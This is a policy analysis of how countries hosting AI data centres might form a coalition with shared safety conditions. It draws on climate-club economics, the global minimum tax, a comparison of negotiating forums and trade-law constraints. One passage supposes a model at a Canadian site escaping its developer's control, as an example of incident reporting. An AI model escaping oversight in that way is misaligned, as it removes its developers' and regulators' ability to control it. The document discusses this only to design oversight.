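A climate club is a group of countries that accept a common climate rule and penalise outsiders, or reserve benefits for members, so that countries are better off joining. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled a club whose members keep their carbon prices at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. The tariff is meant to get countries to join, so it does not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods.

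The model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which acts in its own economic interest. Each region weighs what it spends on cutting emissions, the climate damage it avoids, and what it gains or loses from tariffs. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each combination, a program let randomly chosen groups of regions join or leave if doing so benefited the group, and stopped when no further change would help.

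Nordhaus illustrates the choice with the United States, assuming that all other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | Result if the US joins | Result if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by staying out and letting others cut emissions. With a tariff, it loses $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gains $36.7 billion by joining, because it can then charge the tariff on the countries still outside.

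Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25, every region joined once the tariff reached about 2%. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. Most combinations of carbon price and tariff produced a stable club, but six did not.

The $100 club fails because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the penalty for staying out does not increase. At mid-range tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target because so few regions joined. Similarly, if host countries added costly conditions for AI data centres without adding benefits, their stricter rules could end up covering fewer data centres.

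A small tariff like Nordhaus's usually benefits the country that charges it, so members gain by carrying out the threat. Most other sanctions hurt the countries that impose them as well as their targets. For example, a host that disconnected data centres would hurt its own hospitals that use them.

However, Nordhaus's model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would change international trade law to forbid retaliation. He presents the results as an extended example, not a treaty proposal, and warns of the danger to open trade. The results are good evidence that a modest penalty can change countries' incentives, but weak evidence that governments would accept one.

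### Applying the logic to data centres

Hosting conditions provide earlier warning of serious incidents and better protection of model weights, which make every country a little safer, including those outside the coalition. They also protect members from being undercut by each other, but not by hosts that stay out.

A member country pays for inspectors, may annoy the US government, and loses any projects that the conditions drive away. It loses fewer projects as more rival hosts join, because developers have fewer other places to go. Hosting conditions therefore differ from Barrett's example, in which a country has more to gain by staying out as the agreement grows. A coalition of hosts might be hard to start but easier to hold together once most of the rivals have joined.

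An outside country free-rides when it takes projects diverted from member countries. A member can also free-ride by signing the agreement and quietly failing to enforce it. Companies can avoid the rules by serving customers in member countries from sites in non-member countries.

Hosts have no obvious equivalent of the tariff. They could tax computing that their residents buy from non-member countries, but this would resemble a tariff based on the carbon content of imports, which Nordhaus found does little to make countries join. The tax also wouldn't apply to a data centre in Malaysia that serves Chinese customers. A tariff on all of Malaysia's exports would hurt more, but few governments would start a trade dispute over chip registration. A coalition would therefore have to rely mainly on benefits reserved for members.

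### A model with six hosts

Suppose six equal hosts compete for the same data centres. Each gains 4 units from applying the conditions, through better information and security, and loses 2 units for every rival that stays outside. If n hosts join, then 6 − n stay out, and each member's result is:

4 − 2 × (6 − n) = 2n − 8

A host that acts alone loses 6. With three members, each loses 2; with four, each breaks even; and with all six, each gains 4. If membership also brings each member a benefit worth 2 that outsiders cannot get, each member's result becomes 2n − 6, where n is the number of members, and three members are enough to break even.

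A host that would only break even as a member has reason to stay out if it can do better outside. An outsider that attracts diverted projects gains from each member's loss, though it may have to give developers part of this gain in tax breaks. Suppose it keeps 0.5 units per member. A host that leaves a coalition of n members then gets 0.5 × (n − 1), because n − 1 members remain.

| Members | Each member's result | Result with a benefit worth 2 | What a member would get by leaving |
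|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 |

Without the benefit, the coalition now needs five members instead of four, because a member of a group of four would gain 1.5 by leaving. With the benefit, it needs four instead of three.

If outsiders keep 1 unit for each member, even a coalition of all six fails without a benefit, because a member that gets 4 inside would get 5 by leaving. If they keep the full 2 units that each member loses, no coalition of any size can hold together unless the benefit is worth at least 6. Outsiders' gains therefore matter as much as members' losses, and are harder to estimate because they depend on the tax breaks and other terms that each outsider offers.

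Safety information that reaches everyone, such as members' incident reports, gives a host no reason to join. However useful the information is, the host benefits from it whether or not it joins.

The model leaves out the United States, which would compete with all six hosts whatever they did. If each member also lost 1 unit to American sites, it would take five members to break even, before counting any gains to outsiders. Real hosts also differ in size, so France's absence would harm the others more than Norway's would.

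No government wants to join first, because membership leaves the first three worse off until a fourth joins. The governments could solve this by making the agreement take effect only when five of them have ratified it. Each could then sign without risking a period as one of two or three members. The clause would not stop a member from leaving later if countries outside the agreement began to offer developers better terms.

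### Which benefits members can withhold

Some benefits would persuade a government to join, and others would persuade a company to comply. In the model, a benefit for governments adds directly to a member's result, while a benefit for companies reduces the member's losses by keeping projects in its territory. If a benefit for companies halved the loss for each outside rival from 2 units to 1, a member's result would be n − 2, and two members could break even. This calculation again ignores what outsiders gain.

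| Benefit | Can members deny it to outside countries? | Can they deny it to companies that avoid the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster approvals | No, since any host can speed up its own | Yes |
| Shared inspections | Yes | Yes |
| Public contracts | Only in part | Yes |
| Pooled research compute | Yes | Yes, but large companies have their own |
| Market access | Only in part | Yes |

Faster approvals help a host get companies to comply, but a host can offer them without being a member, as Malaysia did when it shortened the wait for a grid connection. The advantage disappears if a rival outside the group speeds up its own approvals by the same amount.

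**Shared inspections** are easier to reserve for members. Much of what an inspector would check, such as how a developer controls access to its model weights, is the same at every site the developer uses. If Canada has already checked this, Japan could accept the result and inspect only the building and the chips. A host with two large sites could also borrow inspectors instead of training its own. The savings grow with each new member, but they are small for a company with one site and probably small compared with the value of a data centre.

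Public contracts would matter more to the large cloud companies. Members could agree to buy computing only from companies that meet the conditions at all their large sites in member countries. A company that followed the rules in Japan but ignored them in Canada could not keep its contracts with either government. This would not penalise countries that stay out, because companies could still qualify regardless of what they did at sites there. A broader rule could require contractors to meet the conditions at every site they own, but Canada, for example, would then be setting terms for data centres in Texas through its purchasing rules.

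**Pooled research compute** is the clearest example of a benefit that members can keep to themselves. They could pay for a cluster together and give accounts only to researchers from member countries. But members would have to fund the cluster, so it is a net benefit only to the extent that researchers gain more from it than it costs. EU countries already share a programme for large computing centres, so a shared cluster might attract Canada or Britain more than France.

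Market access is the closest substitute for Nordhaus's tariff. Members could require any company that sells AI services to their residents to report its largest training runs, wherever they take place, and block companies that refuse. This would cover a developer that had moved its training to Malaysia to avoid reporting. But developers might doubt that members would carry out the threat, because blocking a leading AI model would deprive members' own companies and hospitals of it, whereas a tariff brings in revenue. A modest fee for companies that refuse to report would be more credible than a ban, though both would raise questions of trade law.

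Members might also be tempted to offer special terms to a reluctant government. Nordhaus's model excludes such payments because they can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three countries share a surplus of 300 equally, and a majority can change the agreement. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the others more than 110 to form a new majority, and the bargaining can continue in this way. Fixed benefits on the same terms for every member would give governments less to renegotiate.

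### The global minimum tax as a test

The closest precedent for such a coalition is the 15% minimum tax on multinational groups with revenue above €750 million. Governments had long competed for these companies by cutting taxes, much as hosts might compete for data centres by waiving conditions. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reports that over 135 states joined the wider reform that includes the tax in 2021. The EU adopted a directive on the tax in 2022, and Britain passed its law in 2023.

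No country has to adopt the tax. According to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), participating governments agree only to apply the rules consistently if they adopt them, and to accept other countries' use of them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosted the negotiations.

The rules give several governments a chance to collect the missing tax. A company that earns $100 million in a tax haven charging 5% owes another $10 million to reach 15%, leaving aside some allowances. The haven can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If that country has not adopted the rules either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". They divide it using a formula based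 on the group's activity in each country, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains.

The backstop reduces what a country gains by staying out. Without it, a haven that kept its 5% rate would attract companies from countries that charged 15%. Under the backstop, a company pays 15% whether or not the haven adopts the tax, so the haven does best to adopt it and keep the extra $10 million rather than let other governments have it. In the six-host model, this is like reducing an outsider's gain from diverted projects to zero or less.

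Early signs are consistent with this. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects press reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large revenues from the tax. Guernsey's Treasury lead told the *Financial Times* in October 2026 that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the increase. The official has an interest in the policy, and an Oxford tax specialist in the same report expects the longer-term effects to become clear only over the next few years. Still, the statement suggests that companies do not leave at once when a common rule removes much of a location's tax advantage.

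The tax has not ended competition between governments. The 2026 changes let countries keep some tax incentives tied to local spending, up to 5.5% of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of buildings and equipment, whichever is greater. Data centres employ few people but have expensive equipment, so a company that writes off $1 billion of chips a year in one country could keep up to $55 million of such incentives. Hosts with common safety conditions would likewise still compete on tax, land and power.

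### When the companies' home country objects

The United States withdrew its support in January 2025. The Trump administration objected that the rules gave other countries power over American income, and it threatened to retaliate. Congress then considered a tax measure called section 899. It would have raised US taxes on certain companies and investors from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", a term that included the backstop, according to EY's *G7 statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two); Canada rescinds tax*.

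On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025) agreed in principle to exclude US-headed groups from both the income inclusion rule and the backstop. It called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding. Britain, Canada, Japan, France and Germany, all G7 members and likely members of a hosting coalition, had therefore accepted an exemption for American companies within about five months of the US withdrawal.

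In January 2026, the 147 members of the OECD-led negotiations turned this understanding into a "side-by-side" system. It exempts a company from the two rules if its home country has suitable minimum taxes. Other countries can apply, but the United States is the only one listed so far, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The EU has confirmed that the exemption applies under EU law, as Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026) notes. American companies remain under the ordinary rules for 2024 and 2025.

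Large American companies still have to pay the domestic top-up taxes in each country that has adopted them, as do large groups based elsewhere. Zorka Milin, who campaigns for corporate transparency, told the International Bar Association that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax".

The exemption also weakens havens' reason to join. If a haven has no top-up tax, other participating countries can no longer collect the missing $10 million from an American company under the two rules, although the company still faces US minimum taxes. The haven might therefore gain again by staying out. The OECD members have promised to review the system by 2029, and they will check whether profits have shifted to low-tax countries that have not adopted a top-up tax.

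A hosting coalition should expect the same pattern of resistance. The domestic top-up tax, which survived, lets a country tax activity on its own territory on the same terms for every company. American companies escaped the rules that let other countries tax profits earned elsewhere, including the backstop. Registering a site in Canada, inspecting it and reporting incidents there resemble the domestic top-up tax. Requiring a company to follow the conditions in Malaysia before it can sell services in Canada resembles the backstop. A duty to report a training run that took place partly in Canada and partly in Texas falls somewhere between them.

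An exemption from the local rules would weaken hosting conditions more than the tax exemption weakened the minimum tax. If Washington won a complete exemption, the conditions would apply to very little, because most of the owners and developers they cover are American. The coalition could more safely accept American rules as equivalent on particular points, such as New York's deadline for incident reports.

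After the United States objected, the tax agreement lost its backstop for American companies, even though many countries had already made the agreement law. A new coalition would probably have less support, so it should not depend on a market-access rule to hold its members together. Suppose four of the six hosts join because such a rule brings each of them a benefit worth 2. If the United States persuades them to drop the rule, each member's payoff falls from 2 to zero, while a host that leaves could gain 1.5 from diverted projects. The coalition would then need a fifth member or another benefit to replace the lost one.

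## Choosing where to negotiate

Countries negotiated the global minimum tax through the OECD, but no existing body is an obvious place to negotiate hosting conditions for AI data centres. The host countries could use one of several bodies where some of the relevant governments already discuss AI, or they could set up a new one.

### Six tests for a forum

A government comparing these options can ask six questions:

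1. Are the right hosts members? A forum without France, for example, would lack one of the largest planned hosts.
2. Does the mandate cover rules, or only methods? Officials who meet to compare ways of testing AI models cannot promise that their countries will inspect data centres.
3. Can one member block a decision? If so, the text will be only as strong as the most reluctant government allows.
4. Is there a secretariat? Someone has to keep the drafts, arrange meetings and chase late replies.
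5. Can it handle secret information? Chip counts are commercially sensitive, and a report on stolen model weights may explain how the thief got in.
6. How fast can it act? If the largest AI data centre keeps doubling in power capacity every ten months, it will be about twelve times larger after a three-year negotiation.

A forum's mandate and its members' veto powers deserve the most weight because they are the hardest to change. Governments can lend staff to a forum that has none, but a member with a veto can block a proposal to remove it.

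### The Evaluation Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Evaluation Network) already includes many of the countries likely to adopt common conditions. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). Germany, Sweden, Finland and Denmark are represented only through the EU, and Norway is not a member.

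In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members adopted the current name and focused their work on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Britain became coordinator, so it helps shape the programme but has no authority over the other members.

The members have tested models together since 2024, when several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. In San Diego they agreed on some principles, which Britain's AI Security Institute lists in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should state what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and say how uncertain the results are. The members did not settle how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous capabilities, or how flexible a standard report form should be.

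The Network took 20 months to produce its first guidance document, which it completed at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document is not binding. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping proper logs. The members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

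#### Why it cannot set hosting conditions

Most of the Network's members take part through institutes that study models. These institutes can agree on a test, which is a scientific task, but requiring a company to register its chips takes legal power. Neither the British nor the Canadian institute can attach a condition to a grid connection or fine a data centre's landlord.

Ministers could give the Network a new mandate, but the United States would have to agree or leave, which looks unlikely at present. In September 2026 a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). A dispute over inspections might also end the members' existing technical cooperation.

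The Network could still help a coalition that set its rules elsewhere. Suppose a model running at a 150 MW site in Canada escapes its developer's control. The hosting conditions would determine which company had to report the escape and by when. The Network's methods would help experts in Canada and Japan test the same model and get comparable results, and inspectors could use those methods too. The Network's members have also begun to consider what such a report should leave out. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

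### The G7, the OECD and the G20

The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. The EU also attends, but South Korea and Australia are not members. The group has no secretariat and works by consensus, but it can produce a text quickly when its leaders agree. In 2023, it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI about five months after the Hiroshima summit.

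France hosted the 2026 G7 summit at Evian in June. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called that week for a US-led coalition to establish AI rules and standards. Their support for common rules is useful to a host coalition, since their companies would have to file many of the reports. But they want Washington to lead, and might not accept conditions that hosts wrote without it. Another reason for caution about the G7 is that its other members accepted an exemption for American companies from the minimum tax. The United States is due to take over the G7 presidency in 2027.

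Nearly all the likely hosts belong to the OECD, including South Korea, Australia and the Nordic countries. The organisation has a large professional staff and long experience of helping governments exchange confidential tax data. It can adopt binding decisions, but any member can block one by voting against it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect governments to need broad groups such as the G7 or OECD to prevent a race to the bottom on taxation and intellectual property. Competition between hosts to waive safety conditions is a similar problem, although they do not apply their argument to it.

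A member that abstains from an OECD decision is not bound by it and does not stop the others from adopting it. In 1974, some members used this rule to create the International Energy Agency within the OECD, while France abstained and stayed out. Hosts could try the same approach, but only if the United States was willing to abstain. It would be more realistic to ask the OECD's staff for technical help, such as a common format for incident reports.

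#### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham is seeking agreement on four "guardrails":

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
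- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second resembles the incident reports in the example conditions. The third is closer to testing a developer's work than to inspecting a building. None of the four mentions data centres, so a government could sign the Compact without registering any chips.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Britain will first need to win agreement on technical standards for advanced AI, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Pagoulatos, 2026), a Greek news report on an analysis by Politico. The same report describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a tight timetable.

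The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it could give common principles a much wider reach than a group of allies could. Having both countries as members also makes it hard to agree on detailed rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes them as moving further apart. The G20 is also weak. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?* points out that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents all missed the 2025 summit, and that the United States has disinvited South Africa from the one in Miami.

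Britain plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Taking the same approach to hosting conditions could delay them. Ministers need not wait for an agreement, because the cyber security bill already before parliament could support some of the conditions.

### Pax Silica

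Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Its scope runs from minerals and chips to data centres and models. American policy in this field also covers governance standards, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. A standard for protecting model weights might therefore fit within Pax Silica, but a duty to admit foreign inspectors would fit much less easily.

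A smaller US-led group formed in November 2026, when the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, as EconoTimes reports in *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Governments worried about Chinese theft have good reason to agree on locks, passwords and network security, but less reason to tell one another about an American company's training runs.

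Membership of Pax Silica may also restrict which other groups a country can join. Brookings describes a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI. The draft, which Reuters reported in August, says that Pax Silica signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target appears to be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. But the draft does not name China, and Washington could apply the same wording to a group of allied hosts.

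Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter, so the letter is weak evidence of settled policy. Hosts can still reduce the risk by keeping their agreement narrow. A group that registers data centres on its own territory duplicates little of Pax Silica's work on minerals and chips, and less than a rival scheme for buying chips would.

### An agreement built around the EU

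The EU passes three of the tests easily. It can make binding law, it has the European Commission as a secretariat, and a single member state usually cannot block single-market legislation. Brookings stresses that the EU's long-term budget needs unanimity, but that rule would affect a jointly funded computing cluster more than a duty to report incidents. The EU also has agreements with Britain and Canada on exchanging classified information.

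The EU's main weaknesses as a place to negotiate are membership and speed. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea are not members, so if they copied the relevant parts, they would be adopting rules they had no vote on. They could instead negotiate a separate agreement with the EU as equals and borrow its definitions. This would take longer than copying the rules, but less time than writing every definition from scratch.

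The hosts cannot avoid the EU by negotiating with France and Germany alone. EU law bars member states from making international agreements that could affect common EU rules, and the AI Act already covers large models and serious incidents. France could probably promise to count the chips in its data centres, but a promise about reporting training runs might need the EU's approval or participation.

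### A new group led by Britain and Canada

A new group could write its own mandate and voting rules. Several British institutions have suggested that Britain and Canada work together. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes a partnership between them to deploy AI, arguing that middle powers need to combine their expertise, resources and standards. The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* argues more broadly for a middle-power coalition and describes the 2027 G20 summit as a chance to show leadership. Both proposals show interest in the partnership, but neither is about data centre safety, so they do not show support for the example conditions.

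The two countries would make a small coalition, with about a fifth of the AI capacity that Europe, South Korea and Canada would have if developers built everything they have announced. Adding Germany and Norway would raise the group's share to a third, and adding France as well would raise it to about 60%.

Britain and Canada already share intelligence with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, which should make it easier to exchange secret reports. The group would have no secretariat at first. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and its staff could help with technical drafting, but someone else would need to organise the legal negotiations.

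Brookings recommends that its proposed coalition approve major spending decisions by supermajority and leave technical ones to specialists. Hosts could adapt this by letting, for example, four governments in a group of six revise the incident report form, while still requiring each government's consent for any new duty on companies. A member under American pressure could then refuse a new duty for itself but could not stop the others from updating the form.

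Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, published in October 2026, says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by Chatham House in December 2026, says that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. A group of willing hosts can start without the great powers, but a global agreement to prevent loss of control over AI has to include the countries that build the most powerful systems.

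The jobs of global broker and bloc leader could also conflict. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. Washington might trust Britain less in that role if Britain also led a middle-power bloc. Britain could lower this risk by letting Canada chair the host group during 2027.

### With or without the United States

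Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for a coalition that includes the United States. They want a "loose network of partners" without a formal international structure, in which different groups handle different problems. Members could adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting, and recognise one another's safety tests. Those that meet shared standards, for example on data centre security, could receive favourable access to chips. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, go further and call for shared public institutions as well as compatible standards.

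The Carnegie study favours keeping the United States in the coalition, partly because allies still depend on its technology and capital. Without the United States, the coalition might also lack the scale to compete with China, or might drive members into partnerships with governments that do not share their principles. The study also warns against regulation that reaches beyond a country's borders and imposes heavy costs on companies. It mainly aims to keep AI development in democracies, and treats safety rules as one part of that effort.

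Brookings argues that middle powers need their own framework, which would work within Pax Silica where interests align and alongside it where they differ. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) similarly finds that a strategy based only on closeness to the United States "looks less sensible with every passing day". Brookings is mainly concerned with computing capacity and public purchasing, so its argument only partly applies to safety conditions.

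The choice would affect each of the example conditions differently:

| Condition | With the United States | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Could cover most of the world's AI compute, if Washington agreed to register American sites | Covers members' own sites |
| Training reports | Could include runs held entirely in the United States, but Washington might refuse or raise the threshold | Covers runs that use a member's site |
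| Model weights | One standard, with better intelligence about likely thieves | Members can set a standard but may know less about the threats |
| Incident reports | Could include incidents where most frontier development takes place | Covers incidents at members' sites |
| Inspection | Washington might block it for everyone | Members can inspect on their own territory |

American membership would also reduce leakage, because a developer could no longer escape the conditions by moving from Canada to Texas. This benefit depends on the United States applying the conditions at home. If it joined without doing so, the hosts would have given it a veto, and developers could still move there to avoid the conditions.

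Another weakness of a loose network is that it gives members little protection from one another, though it can spread good practice. If Canada quietly waived inspections to win a 300 MW site, Britain would have no agreed procedure for objecting. Brookings makes a related point about Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure that had a standards association but little money and nobody responsible for delivering a product. Hosting conditions need much less money than a cloud service, but each member still needs a named authority responsible for enforcement.

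Leaving the United States out risks retaliation. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contract terms, impose trade measures on semiconductors or use security ties to discourage members. Even a small group would be exposed, since its data centres run on American chips.

Host countries would do better to start negotiating safety conditions in a group that does not need American consent but cooperates with Washington on security. They already have authority over their own territory and can, without American help, apply the conditions that the United States would be most likely to veto. This would change if Washington offered to register its own sites, because the added coverage would outweigh some loss of strictness.

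### A workable division of labour

| Forum | Right hosts? | Can it set rules? | Can one member block? | Secretariat | Secret information | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Network | Many, plus the US | No, methods only | Probably | British coordinator | Sharing rules unsettled | 20 months to first guidance |
| G7 | Some, plus the US | Political promises only | Yes | None | Through members' own agencies | Months |
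| OECD | Nearly all, plus the US | Yes | Yes | Large | Experience with tax data | Probably years |
| G20 | Many, plus the US and China | Political promises only | Yes | None | Poor fit | Within a one-year presidency, at best |
| Pax Silica | Several, plus the US | Possibly on security | The US, in practice | US government convenes it | Possible among close allies | Probably months |
| EU-based agreement | Mostly EU members at first | Yes | Usually not | European Commission | Agreements with some partners | Probably years |
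| British-Canadian group | Two at first | Yes, through national law | Founders decide | None at first | Good among close allies | Possibly a year or two |

No forum meets every criterion, but the hosts can divide the work among several. The small group would draft the duties to register sites, report training runs and incidents, and admit inspectors. It would invite the EU from the beginning, because the group needs France's sites and has to make its reporting duties compatible with the AI Act. The agreement could take effect once five hosts had ratified it.

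The Evaluation Network would supply test methods and help standardise the technical parts of incident reports. The hosts could work with the United States on the standard for protecting model weights, through Pax Silica or existing links between security agencies. OECD staff could help with forms and statistics. At the G20, Britain could seek support for the principle that developers should report serious incidents, without asking China or the United States to accept the hosts' inspection rules.

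Under this arrangement, the group would still depend on bodies it does not control. If the United States blocked a new edition of the security standard, for example, members would have an outdated one. The hosts' agreement should therefore let them keep the last edition in force and add their own requirements until the larger group agrees on a replacement.

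## Checking the conditions against trade agreements

The governments that might adopt common hosting conditions have already signed trade agreements that limit what they can demand of foreign companies, so their lawyers would have to check each condition against those agreements. A government that breaks an agreement may face a complaint from another government or a claim for compensation from the affected company. The United States can also retaliate against a rule that breaks no agreement.

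### The promises and their exceptions

The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, contains all the kinds of commitment relevant to the conditions. Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan are members, but South Korea, the EU and the United States are not.

Article 14.13 of its digital trade chapter, available in the Belt and Road Portal's *Electronic Commerce*, bars a government from requiring a foreign company to "use or locate computing facilities" in the country as a condition for doing business there. Article 14.17 bars a government from demanding a foreign program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition for selling or using the program.

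The investment chapter in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* requires a government to treat investors from other member countries at least as well as its own investors "in like circumstances", and at least as well as those from any other country. Article 9.10 also bans governments from making certain demands of investors, such as requiring them to buy local goods or hand technology to a local company. The ban covers only the demands listed in the article. None of the five example conditions is on the list, though careless wording could bring one within it.

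Some existing data centre policies look more open to challenge. Article 9.10.2 bars governments from granting an advantage on condition that the recipient favours local goods, so Britain's Data Centre Covenant could conflict with it if ministers strictly enforced the preference for British suppliers and AI hardware. The Covenant's apprenticeships are safer, because the same article lets governments attach conditions about training workers.

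CPTPP also has an exception that lets a government require local computing for a "legitimate public policy objective", if the rule is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection and goes no further than the objective requires. *Exceptions and General Provisions*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), contains further exceptions for matters such as public order and health, which cover the digital chapter but not the investment chapter. The EU-Canada agreement gives governments more freedom. Lewik's *Article 8.5 Performance requirements CETA* shows that it limits demands on investors in much the same way, but the public-security exception in Lewik's *Article 28.3 General exceptions CETA* also applies to those limits.

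CPTPP's security exception applies to the whole agreement and allows any measure that a government itself "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Essential Security for the United States in TPP and Beyond* (2015) warned that this broad wording could undermine the agreement's protections. Hosts could reasonably use the exception to defend rules against the theft of model weights. If they also used it to defend a register of buildings, they would find it harder to object when other governments called ordinary trade barriers security measures.

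### Which agreements bind which hosts

| Agreement | Prospective members bound | Requiring local computing | Demanding source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan | Ban with a public-policy exception | Ban for mass-market software only |
| USMCA | Canada | Ban with no exception in the clause itself | Ban, except in a specific investigation or inspection |
| EU-Britain | EU countries, Britain | Ban | Ban with exceptions for courts and some regulators |
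| EU-Japan | EU countries, Japan | Ban since 2024 | Ban with a few exceptions |
| EU-South Korea, signed in 2026 | EU countries, South Korea | Ban with an exception that mentions safe AI | Ban, but regulators keep access |
| US-South Korea | South Korea | No ban, only a promise to try to avoid barriers to data flows | No clause |
| WTO services agreement | All | No specific clause | No clause |

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement requires equal treatment only in the service sectors that each country has opened. Most rich countries have opened computer services, so the example conditions have to give foreign cloud companies equal treatment even where no newer agreement applies.

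Most owners of large sites would be American, so promises to the United States matter most. An American company has no rights under CPTPP's digital chapter unless it invests through a subsidiary in a member country. CPTPP's Article 9.10 protects investments from any country, but another member's government would normally have to bring a case under it.

Canada has made stricter promises to the United States under USMCA, the North American trade agreement, whose digital chapter is in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023). Public Citizen, an American campaign group, observes that USMCA allows far fewer departures from its rules than the text that became CPTPP. Canada could still use the general and security exceptions elsewhere in USMCA. Japan made similar promises on local computing and source code in a 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States.

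USMCA's future is uncertain. On 1 July 2026 the United States refused to extend it, which started a series of annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). It remains in force until 2036 (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*). In November Mark Carney described Canada's talks with Washington as "two steps forward, one step back" (quoted in Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*).

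Canada therefore has to draft its conditions to fit the current USMCA text and expect Washington to seek changes at the yearly reviews. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from the trade-compliance association ICPA, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible change. ICPA has found no published US proposal covering the whole digital chapter.

The EU and South Korea have only recently signed their digital trade agreement. The EU needs the European Parliament's consent to ratify it, according to *EU and the Republic of Korea sign landmark Digital Trade Agreement*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

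### Local-computing rules and rules for chosen sites

A local-computing rule requires a company to compute in a country if it wants to do business there, while a hosting condition applies only if the company chooses to compute there. Suppose a Canadian bank uses an AI service that runs in Texas. A local-computing rule would force the service to move to Canada. The example conditions would let it stay in Texas and would affect the provider only if it built or rented a large site in Canada.

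The example conditions therefore do not breach the bans on local-computing rules, but adding a small practical requirement could put a government in breach. If Canada required a company to keep the records used in each inspection on a server in Canada, it would be dictating where the company processes its data. Canada could instead require the company to show inspectors the records on request, wherever it stores them.

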